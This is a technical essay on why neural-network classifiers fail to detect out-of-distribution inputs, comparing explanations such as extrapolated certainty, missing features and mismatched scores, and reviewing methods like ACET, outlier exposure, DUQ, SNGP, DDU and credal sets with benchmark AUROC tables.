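The effect on a whole benchmark depends on what share of its familiar images are such photographs, because overall AUROC is the average across groups of familiar images, weighted by group size. If a fifth of the familiar images had an AUROC of 0.6 and the rest 0.8, the overall AUROC would be 0.76.

Wrong labels in the training data cause similar confusion. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that when networks were trained on mislabelled data, their low-confidence mistakes on familiar inputs received much the same scores as OOD inputs. Such mistakes made up 93.2% of all errors on familiar inputs in the pooled results.

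The opposite failure is a confident label on an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, and its confidence on dogs was nearly identical to its confidence on trucks. They found the same problem in networks trained on ImageNet, where every logit-based score they tried did about as well as guessing on the "Striped" class of the Textures dataset.

The stripes are weaker evidence for their view than the dogs are. Li and colleagues also plotted the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 and found OOD classes that lay far from the decision boundary and received high confidence, but extrapolated certainty would produce the same pattern.

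### What an oracle can and cannot show

Li and colleagues tried to measure how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on features from both ID and OOD images and testing it on held-out images from the same datasets. Real detectors never get to train on the OOD dataset they are tested on. If even the oracle confuses some of the images, they argue, no detector using the same features can separate them, so they treat one minus the oracle's AUROC as irreducible error. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still above 5% for the largest model, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which was trained on images from across the internet.

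"Irreducible" is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier could do better than a linear one. If OOD inputs formed a ring around the familiar ones, no straight line would separate the two groups well, but distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. The limit also applies only to the network's last hidden layer, and earlier layers may keep information that the last one loses.

Whether the oracle is linear seems to matter little in practice. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) trained linear and nonlinear oracles on rescaled features from 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. Compared with the linear oracle, the nonlinear one raised average AUROC from 98.9% to 99.1% on ImageNet and slightly lowered it on CIFAR-100.

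The main experiment casts doubt on what an oracle measures. It trains an oracle on several OOD datasets and tests it on another that was not used in training. The table compares the oracle's results with those of VarRatio, a score that uses distances to the training classes and needs no OOD data.

| AUROC, % | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear oracle, OOD dataset seen in training | 98.9 | 94.5 |
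| Linear oracle, OOD dataset left out | 91.7 | 74.7 |
| VarRatio | 89.1 | 80.8 |

On CIFAR-100, an oracle trained on other OOD datasets did worse than a score computed without them. Much of the oracle's apparent skill came from recognising a particular dataset, which would not help it detect other unfamiliar inputs. The performance gap between a detector and an oracle therefore overstates how much a better general-purpose detector could gain.

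This agrees with another result from Li and colleagues. They recomputed the Mahalanobis distance using only the directions in feature space that best separated the ID images from a given OOD dataset. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that worked for ImageNet-OOD made a vision transformer worse at detecting textures and wildlife. Choosing the right directions therefore requires examples of the OOD data.

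Balachandran gives a mathematical reason for this. If OOD features are shifted from ID features by a vector $\Delta$ and both have covariance $\Sigma$, the AUROC of a Gaussian detector trained only on ID data depends on the length $\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\rVert$ and not on the direction of the shift. An oracle detector is given the direction, so it can ignore variation in all other directions.

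The best ordinary detector is often only modestly worse than a linear oracle. In Balachandran's 19 tests without contaminated data, the gap between them was 0.001 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and between 0.02 and 0.10 for most of the harder pairs. It reached 0.29 only for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware.

### Restoring the missing features

If missing features cause a failure, putting them back should help even when the scoring function stays the same. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on training sets whose images all come from one visual domain, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs.

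Properties shared by all the training images cannot help a network tell the classes apart, so representing them does not reduce the training loss, and penalties on large weights make the network less likely to represent them. In severe cases, the features of $C$ classes vary almost entirely within $C-1$ directions, the number needed to separate the classes. An image from another domain may differ from the training images mostly in ways the network no longer represents, and then both distance scores and softmax scores fail to detect it.

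The researchers added a second training task that made the network reproduce part of DINOv2's features, after removing the directions that separated the classes. They discarded the extra components after training and applied the usual scores. Averaged over eight training sets, FPR@95 for images from other domains fell by 11.6 percentage points with MDS and 12.9 with a nearest-neighbour score. Classification accuracy stayed about the same, so the network could have kept these features all along without classifying much worse.

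The ordinary networks had weakened the difference, but in 38 of 40 comparisons images from other domains still varied more outside the class directions than familiar images did. No single set of features suits every shift. Detection using DINOv2's own features missed only 1.1% of images from other domains but 81.2% of images from new classes within the training domain.

Li and colleagues report a related pattern among ImageNet classifiers. Some had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the classes in ImageNet-OOD. Their confidence scores were much better for detecting those classes than the scores of other models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. The scores still measured label uncertainty, but they worked better because the networks had learned more about the images.

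### Does more data make ensembles worse detectors?

Li and colleagues argue that the objection also applies to ensembles and Bayesian networks, even though disagreement between networks reflects a lack of knowledge rather than ambiguous labels. They imagine having unlimited ID data. As the data grow, fewer parameter values remain plausible, until all plausible networks make the same predictions and mutual information, which measures their disagreement, falls to zero. Unfamiliar inputs still exist, so low disagreement does not show that an input is familiar.

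In the made-up two-class network with an uncertain slope, four times as much data would typically halve the slope's standard deviation, from 1 to 0.5. Far from the data, the share of sampled networks that agree on the most likely class would then rise from 93.3% to 99.9%, and mutual information would fall from 0.245 to 0.010. The networks would still extrapolate, nearly all in the same direction.

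To test the argument, Li and colleagues took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a Bayesian last layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They used the Laplace approximation, as Kristiadi and colleagues had done. With more training data, the distribution over the weights narrowed and OOD detection worsened towards the level of an ordinary network.

The argument assumes that ID data eventually determine every parameter that matters for OOD inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point out that this may be false, because a network accepts a much wider range of inputs than the training distribution can produce. Disagreement on inputs outside that distribution may persist even with unlimited data.

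A simple example is a diagnosis code that no training patient has, because more patients without the diagnosis provide no information about the code's weight. Suppose the other features of a patient with the code favour survival by a logit gap of 2, and the unknown weight has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. About a quarter of the sampled networks will predict death, however large the training set is. Li and colleagues' argument does apply to a last layer whose input features vary in every direction on familiar data, because those data eventually determine all its weights.

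### Exact Bayesian inference gives no guarantee

D'Angelo and Henning had already questioned whether a perfect Bayesian method would detect unfamiliar inputs. They argued that this depends on the prior over functions, which describes how plausible each possible input–output relationship is before any data are seen.

They imagine a model with only two hypotheses, which disagree about every input. Suppose one gives every patient a 90% risk of death and the other a 10% risk. If nine of the first ten patients die, the evidence favours the high-risk hypothesis by $9^8$ to 1, or about 43 million to 1. The inference is exact, but with this prior, ten patients are enough to remove practically all uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, and therefore about the risk to patients unlike any of them.

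Other priors do tie uncertainty to distance. A Gaussian process with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel assumes that two outputs are related only if their inputs are close together. With a single training point, a length scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.02, the remaining variance at distance $d$ is

$$1 - \frac{e^{-d^2}}{1.02}.$$

The uncertainty is 0.02 at the training point, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. It starts high everywhere and falls only where there are data.

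As a ReLU network becomes infinitely wide, its prior becomes a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the sizes of the inputs and the angle between them, rather than simply on their distance. D'Angelo and Henning computed the exact uncertainty for training points arranged in two rings and found that it was low in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings. Finite networks, which they analysed with an accurate sampling method, behaved similarly. Better approximations to Bayesian inference would therefore not remove the problem.

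A prior that makes a model cautious can also make it less accurate. When the training data came from a noisy sine wave, a prior that favoured repeating patterns gave half the test error of the RBF prior (0.014 compared with 0.029). The model with the repeating prior also remained certain far outside the data. That certainty is correct only if the wave continues, and the training data cannot show whether it does.

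The lack of a guarantee did little harm on real images. D'Angelo and Henning applied exact inference to tasks with two kinds of handwritten digit each, and used the other digits and pictures of clothing as OOD data. The ReLU prior had average AUROCs of 0.884 on the other digits and 0.995 on the clothing. The RBF prior reached 0.892 and 0.979 with one length scale, but only 0.849 and 0.893 with a shorter one. D'Angelo and Henning suggest that distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how similar two images are.

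### Useful detectors and scores that consult the training data

A detector can be useful without being exact, which is one reply to Li and colleagues, but their average FPR@95 for confidence was 66.5%. Among 10,000 inputs of which 100 are unfamiliar, a detector with that rate would flag about 34 of the unfamiliar inputs and 495 of the familiar ones. Only about one warning in 16 would be correct, and few hospitals would accept that from a pure OOD alarm.

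Some of the 495 false alarms may be useful, though. Guerin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor is meant to discard wrong predictions, and that researchers should grade it on that. By this standard, a warning about an ambiguous familiar patient can be useful, and label uncertainty is closer to the right quantity to measure. Label uncertainty still fails when a network confidently assigns a known label to a case from a new class.

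Li and colleagues also distinguish new classes from covariate shifts. For mild covariate shifts, they would often prefer a model that predicts well to one that raises an alarm. Designers deliberately make networks insensitive to many such changes, so a detector that relies on the network's predictions to reveal them works against that design. The original hospital claim concerns covariate shift, so this distinction matters for it. A hospital may not need a warning about a new group if the predictions remain accurate, but it still needs a way to find out whether they are accurate.

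Another reply is that uncertainty does not have to come from label probabilities. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, compute it by comparing an input's features with those of the training examples. Each training example contributes a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how close it is, and the total $e(x)$ measures the evidence near the input. The method then accepts every set of class probabilities $p$ that satisfies

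$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p \,\|\, p) \le \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{e(x)},$$

where $\hat p$ is the weighted share of each class among the nearby examples and $\alpha$ sets how strict the method is. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is 0.023 when the evidence equals 100 examples and 4.6 when it equals half an example. Uncertainty therefore grows as the training data thin out, even if the few nearby examples all have the same label.

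This avoids treating ambiguity as unfamiliarity, but the features still come from a trained classifier. If the network gives an image of a dog features similar to those of a thousand cats, there would be plenty of evidence for the label "cat". Distance scores also leave many errors on difficult images. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark built from ImageNet's validation set, scores based on the Mahalanobis distance were the best for six of eight networks, but FPR@95 was still above 50% for every network.

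### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can distinguish the causes by changing one part of a system and measuring the effect on detection. The table shows the result expected from each cause.

| Change | Extrapolated certainty | Missing features | Mismatched score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the input further out numerically | Often worse | No fixed effect | No fixed effect |
| Use a distance score on the same features | Better | Little change | Often better |
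| Cap the network's internal activations | Often better | Little change | Little change |
| Train for richer features, keep the score | No fixed effect | Better | No fixed effect |
| Remove ambiguous familiar inputs from the test | Little change | Little change | Better |

The ResNet tests on corrupted hospital values produced the first three results expected if the network extrapolates its certainty. The case of dogs among cats fits the explanation that the network is missing features, as does the improvement of single-domain networks with richer features. The case of crowded ImageNet photographs fits the explanation that the score is mismatched.

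Some failures have more than one cause. Pearce and colleagues estimated that confident extrapolation caused part of the error on image benchmarks and that overlapping features caused a larger part. Both explanations also apply to a creatinine value entered in the wrong unit. If the value were real, near-certainty that the patient will die might be the right answer to the question the classifier was trained on. But the hospital needs a warning that the value is wrong, which label uncertainty is not designed to provide. This mismatch explains why nothing in training held the confidence down, while affine extrapolation explains why the confidence rises with the size of the error.

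The wrong-question argument cannot predict that rise. It implies only that confidence need not have any particular relation to familiarity, which is compatible with an AUROC of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues greatly enlarged one feature in hospital records, a ResNet tended to be more confident on the altered records than on the unaltered ones, but a transformer did not. Both networks had learned to predict death from the same records, and confidence was scored the same way for both, so the difference must come from how they extrapolate.

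## What changing the extrapolation does to detection

Several methods change how a classifier behaves away from its training data, so their results can serve as a test of whether extrapolated certainty makes detectors fail. If it does, removing that certainty should make the detectors work. If detection stays poor, either the failure has another cause or the method did not change the classifier's behaviour where the unfamiliar inputs lie.

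### Networks that return to equal probabilities

As described earlier, the class probabilities of radial basis function (RBF) networks become nearly equal far from the data, so these networks remove extrapolated certainty by design. The logit of class $k$ is a weighted sum over the $N$ training inputs $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} a_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}.$$

Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training input, and $A$ the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Each exponential is at most $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, so no two logits can differ by more than $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$. Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues converts this into a distance. All $K$ class probabilities lie within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ once

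$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\varepsilon)}\right).$$

Large weights barely delay this. In the earlier example with $A = 10$, the required distance was 2.5, and raising $A$ to 10,000 increases it only to 3.6.

The theorem measures distance between raw inputs. For photographs, this is the distance between pixel values, which is often a poor guide to similarity. Hein and colleagues called a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem, and the infinite-feature extension of Bayesian ReLU networks later provided such a guarantee. For images, Hein and colleagues changed the training instead of the architecture.

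### Training a network to be uncertain about noise

Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds noise images $Z$ to the training data and penalises confidence on them:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_c \ln p_c(Z)\Big].$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second is the average logarithm of the network's confidence on noise. With ten classes, the second term is $-0.05$ at a confidence of 0.95 and reaches its minimum of $-2.30$ when all classes are equally probable. Half of each training batch was noise. Hein and colleagues made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then smoothing the result and stretching its contrast.

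The second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), changes each pixel of each noise image by at most 0.3, searching for the version on which the network is most confident. It then penalises the network's confidence on that version. The table shows the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD data | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, CEDA | AUROC, ACET | Average confidence, ordinary | Average confidence, ACET |
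|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise adjusted for high confidence | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 | 0.738 | 0.745 |
| ImageNet classes not in CIFAR-10 | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.744 |

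ACET reduced FPR@95 on house numbers from 78% to 12%, although the network had never been trained on house numbers. Confidence on familiar images stayed at about 0.95, and test error fell from 8.9% to 8.4%. Accurate classification therefore didn't require high confidence on house numbers. Ordinary training had left the network's behaviour on them unconstrained, as the extrapolation account implies. The result can't completely rule out missing features as a cause, because training on noise may also teach a network to represent properties that it would otherwise ignore.

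Detection of other photographs did not improve, and for the network trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC on classrooms fell slightly. Classrooms count as far from CIFAR-10 in meaning, so this result does not fit the common summary that ACET repairs far OOD detection but not near. Hein and colleagues point to image structure as the reason, since photographs of rooms resemble the training photographs more than noise does. A network trained on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. ACET raised its AUROC from 0.710 to 0.912 on house numbers, but only from 0.690 to 0.698 on classrooms. When the training images were house numbers, which classrooms do not resemble, AUROC on classrooms rose from 0.945 to 0.997.

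The lack of improvement on photographs is weaker evidence than the gain on house numbers. Training on noise teaches the network what to do near noise, so it may still extrapolate certainty elsewhere. The effect can be very local. CEDA lowered confidence on noise to 0.100, but small adjustments to the same noise raised it back to 0.985.

ACET also leaves the ReLU architecture unchanged, so confidence must still approach 1 as an input is scaled up, though this can happen at a much larger scale. The median factor by which random noise had to be multiplied to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to $3 \times 10^{15}$ for MNIST. Detection of valid images can therefore improve greatly while the theorem still holds, because detection depends on how the network behaves before the input reaches its final linear region.

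### Real photographs as outliers

Outlier exposure applies the same idea with real images in place of noise. With $u$ as the uniform distribution over the known classes and $\beta$ as a weight, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[L_{\mathrm{CE}}(y, f(x))\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[L_{\mathrm{CE}}(u, f(x'))\big].$$

Real photographs should constrain the network in regions that noise doesn't reach. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outliers from TIN-597, another image collection. Detection improved on most of the new-class benchmarks but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers.

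Outlier exposure reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% under covariate shift, and also reduced its accuracy on familiar data. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to training for uncertainty over a large and varied set of inputs. ACET did not reduce accuracy on the original test images, perhaps because the noise it trains on is further from anything the network must classify. A hospital that used outlier exposure and expected patients from new places would lose accuracy on the patients the detector is meant to protect.

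A related method gives the network an extra class for everything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had difficulty rejecting hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Like the oracle classifiers trained on particular OOD datasets, it learned much more about the examples it had seen than about unfamiliarity in general.

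### Distance to the class centres

RBF networks need no examples of unfamiliar inputs, but they were long difficult to train on large problems. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, revived them with a method called DUQ, which measures distance between features instead of pixels. A network computes features $f_\theta(x)$, and the score for class $c$ depends on how far they are from that class's centre $e_c$:

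$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert W_c f_\theta(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

$W_c$ is a learned matrix, $n$ is the number of coordinates and $\sigma$ sets the scale. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the value used for images, the score is 0.61 if each coordinate is off by 0.1 and 0.01 if each is off by 0.3. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores need not sum to one, so an input can score low for every class.

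The new output layer corrects extrapolation only in feature space. An unfamiliar input can still receive the features of a familiar one, which van Amersfoort and colleagues call feature collapse. In their example, there are two input variables, and only the sign of $x_1$ determines the class. A network can classify perfectly while ignoring $x_2$. It then gives $(1, 1000)$ the same features as $(1, 0)$, so no score computed from those features can distinguish the two inputs. Whether a score should distinguish them depends on what $x_2$ measures. An abnormal medical measurement should trigger a warning, but a network can reasonably ignore the temperature on a distant planet.

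To discourage collapse, DUQ adds a penalty on the gradient of the summed scores with respect to the input:

$$\lambda\Big(\big\lVert \nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c(x) \big\rVert^2 - 1\Big)^2.$$

If no small change in the input affects a network's scores, the gradient is zero and the penalty is the full $\lambda$. On the half-moon data, a penalty that applied only to large gradients left areas of high certainty far from the training points, while the two-sided version removed them. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative, because the penalty acts only along the direction of the gradient and the network could still be insensitive to changes in other directions.

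Their image experiments separate the effect of the output layer from that of the penalty:

| Model | AUROC, clothing (ID) and digits (OOD) | AUROC, CIFAR-10 (ID) and house numbers (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| DUQ without the penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with the penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 0.861 | 0.933 |

For the clothing network, changing the output layer (and the loss that goes with it) produced almost all of the improvement. This fits well with Pearce and colleagues' estimate for networks trained on clothing, which attributed far more of the lost performance to extrapolation than to overlapping features. For CIFAR-10, the new output layer alone made detection worse than softmax, and detection became better than softmax only when the penalty was added. One would expect this if the network had collapsed some of the differences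 between house numbers and its training photographs. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%.

### Keeping distances intact

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, split the problem into the same two parts. Their method, SNGP, replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. With an RBF kernel, the exact process has the variance

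$$u(x) = 1 - k^\top V k, \qquad k_i = e^{-\lVert h(x) - h(x_i)\rVert^2/2},$$

where $h(x)$ stands for the network's hidden features and the training data determine the matrix $V$. Far from every training example, all the $k_i$ approach zero and the variance approaches 1. The approximation computes its logits from cosines, which stay between $-1$ and 1, so they cannot grow without limit.

The second part, spectral normalisation, limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input. In a network made of residual blocks, each block adds a correction to its input. If no correction can stretch distances by more than a factor $\alpha$ below 1, then after $m$ blocks

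$$(1-\alpha)^m \lVert x - x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^m \lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

Two different inputs therefore can't receive identical features, but this guarantee is weak for deep networks. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten blocks, distances could still shrink about 1,000-fold or grow 58-fold.

Liu and colleagues tested each part alone. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve. This area is 1 for a perfect detector and, unlike AUROC, depends on the ratio of ID to OOD inputs.

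| Model | CIFAR-10, house numbers OOD | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 OOD | CIFAR-100, house numbers OOD | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 |

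For networks trained on CIFAR-100, neither change helped by itself, but the two together did. This is probably because a distance-aware output helps little when the features don't preserve the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, and an ordinary output uses that difference poorly even when they do. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, either change alone produced most of the gain on house numbers.

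SNGP also helped the language model BERT recognise requests outside a chatbot's 150 services, raising AUROC from 0.897 to 0.969. BERT uses layer normalisation and reads words from a fixed vocabulary, so the unlimited growth described in the ReLU theorem can't have caused its original errors. Evidently, a method designed to correct extrapolation can also improve detection for other reasons.

### Density in feature space

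Other methods leave the classifier's output alone and ask how typical its features are. The Mahalanobis distance, the basis of the MDS score, is

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c),$$

where $z$ is the feature vector, $\mu_c$ the average feature vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the features around these averages. It counts deviations relative to their usual size. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 2 adds 16 when the feature's standard deviation is 0.5 but only 0.25 when it is 4.

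Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) combines this approach with spectral normalisation. As *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes it, DDU fits a mixture of Gaussians to the features and uses its density,

$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c),$$

for epistemic uncertainty, while softmax entropy measures only aleatoric uncertainty. Here $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the training data. An ambiguous but familiar image can thus have high entropy without looking unfamiliar.

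Early results were good. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports an AUROC of 89.6% for DDU on house numbers, compared with 82.9% for an ensemble. DUQ was less robust. Training it with its gradient penalty on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet did not produce a usable model, so the researchers had to switch to spectral normalisation. DUQ then reached 88.7%, but with a spread of 6.3 points.

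A density model can fit familiar data worse and still detect OOD inputs better. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. As they did so, the model fitted familiar data worse and worse, while OOD detection steadily improved. Among normalising flows (generative models that compute a density for each image) trained on celebrity faces, those that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs.

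Their one-dimensional example, with ID values centred on 0 and OOD values centred on 2, helps to interpret this. A density model with the correct centre flags values far from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.855. As the model's centre moves towards minus infinity, the fit becomes infinitely bad, but AUROC rises to 0.921 because the detector then flags large values. This gain depends on where the OOD data lie. If the OOD values were centred on $-2$, the same detector would have an AUROC of 0.079, while the correct model would still have 0.855. A badly fitting model can therefore outperform the correct one on a benchmark where its error favours detecting that particular OOD data.

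Softmax saturation can't explain these failures, just as it can't explain those of the density models tested on hospital records. Combining density with confidence doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised confidence score. The sum helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on wildlife photographs or new ImageNet classes.

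### How these methods rank in 2026

Valdenegro-Toro still describes the epistemic uncertainty from DUQ and DDU as high in quality, but recent comparisons are less favourable. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) tested seven methods on classifiers that recognise imagined movements from brain signals. Monte Carlo dropout did best, and DDU and DUQ did worst, averaging 0.08 and 0.12 below plain softmax. A nearest-neighbour score also did slightly worse than softmax, so distance in feature space helped little on these data.

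*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, November 2026) compared a much wider range of methods. The table gives AUROC for some of them, with ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
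| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.861 | 0.890 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| PostNet | 0.837 | 0.887 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| Ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

SNGP, which had beaten ensembles in 2020, did worse than a single ordinary network in all four columns. DDU beat the single network on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it was slightly better on far data and much worse on near data. One possible reason is that ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class while a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, too many to estimate each class's covariance reliably.

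The ImageNet comparison may also put distance-aware models at a disadvantage. Hofman and colleagues fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet for 20 epochs, whereas spectral normalisation is meant to shape the features throughout training. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* cites a 2022 study by Postels and colleagues, who had already warned that such methods are sensitive to architecture and training choices.

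Evidential models were among the worst on ImageNet. In the standard version, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_c$ for each of $K$ classes, and the uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{K}{K + \sum_c e_c}.$$

With ten classes, $u$ is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when the total evidence is 90. The evidence is still an output of the same kind of network, and interpreting it as evidence does not change how it extrapolates. In a ReLU network it can keep growing as inputs move away from the data, so $u$ can fall to zero where it should rise.

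PostNet changes the extrapolation by deriving the evidence from a density estimate in feature space, yet it did worst of all the methods on ImageNet. Its successor, NatPN, has a proof that the estimated density approaches zero far from the data, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.256 for near and 0.220 for far out-of-distribution data. Both models were also poor at ranking their own predictions by reliability, so they may not have learned the task properly. Even so, a guarantee about distant inputs does not ensure good results on ordinary images.

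### Credal sets with and without the training data

The best results in this comparison came from credal methods, which predict a set of plausible class probabilities. The credal wrapper builds its set from an ensemble by taking the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class. The set still depends on how the members extrapolate, so if they all become certain of the same class far from the training data, it shrinks to a single point. A high rank on photographs is therefore little evidence of how the method would handle a laboratory value in the wrong unit.

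Two other credal methods come closer to a controlled test, because both add a credal set to a single trained classifier. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) uses only the logits. Its method, EffCre, raises or lowers each class's logit by the largest constant that doesn't make the training labels too improbable. The range of permitted shifts is the same for every input.

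This leaves extrapolated certainty in place. In a two-class network with a logit gap of 1, shifting the gap by up to 1 in either direction gives probabilities from 0.50 to 0.88. With a gap of 15, as in the made-up network at $x = 10$, the same shifts change the probability by less than one in a million. The method would assign almost no epistemic uncertainty to the distant input.

CreWare, an October 2026 method from Löhr and colleagues, instead widens its set when few training examples have features similar to the input's. It measures similarity with a Gaussian kernel, so it again applies the RBF principle, this time to the features of an ordinary classifier. The table shows AUROC for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

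| OOD data | EffCre | Best other credal method | CreWare |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.859 | 0.918 | 0.931 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.857 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| House numbers | 0.911 | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Scenery (Places365) | 0.871 | 0.920 | 0.941 |

CreWare beat EffCre by about 0.07 on all four datasets, including the two near ones. The classifier's features therefore contained information that was not apparent in its logits, so missing features can't explain all of EffCre's errors on near data. The gain is consistent with both extrapolated certainty and a mismatched score, because a comparison with the training data addresses both.

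The size of the gap is uncertain. In the *probly* comparison, EffCre had AUROCs of only 0.616 and 0.600 on near and far data for CIFAR-10, even though that study also used a ResNet-18 and shares several authors with the other two. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods mean little when one method's result can vary this much between studies.

Löhr and colleagues also tested a covariate shift, the kind of shift described in the original hospital claim. They trained a classifier on microscope images of blood cells and then corrupted the test images with increasing severity. As accuracy fell, CreWare's credal sets grew much more than those of the other methods, which grew only slightly, so CreWare's uncertainty followed the loss of accuracy more closely.
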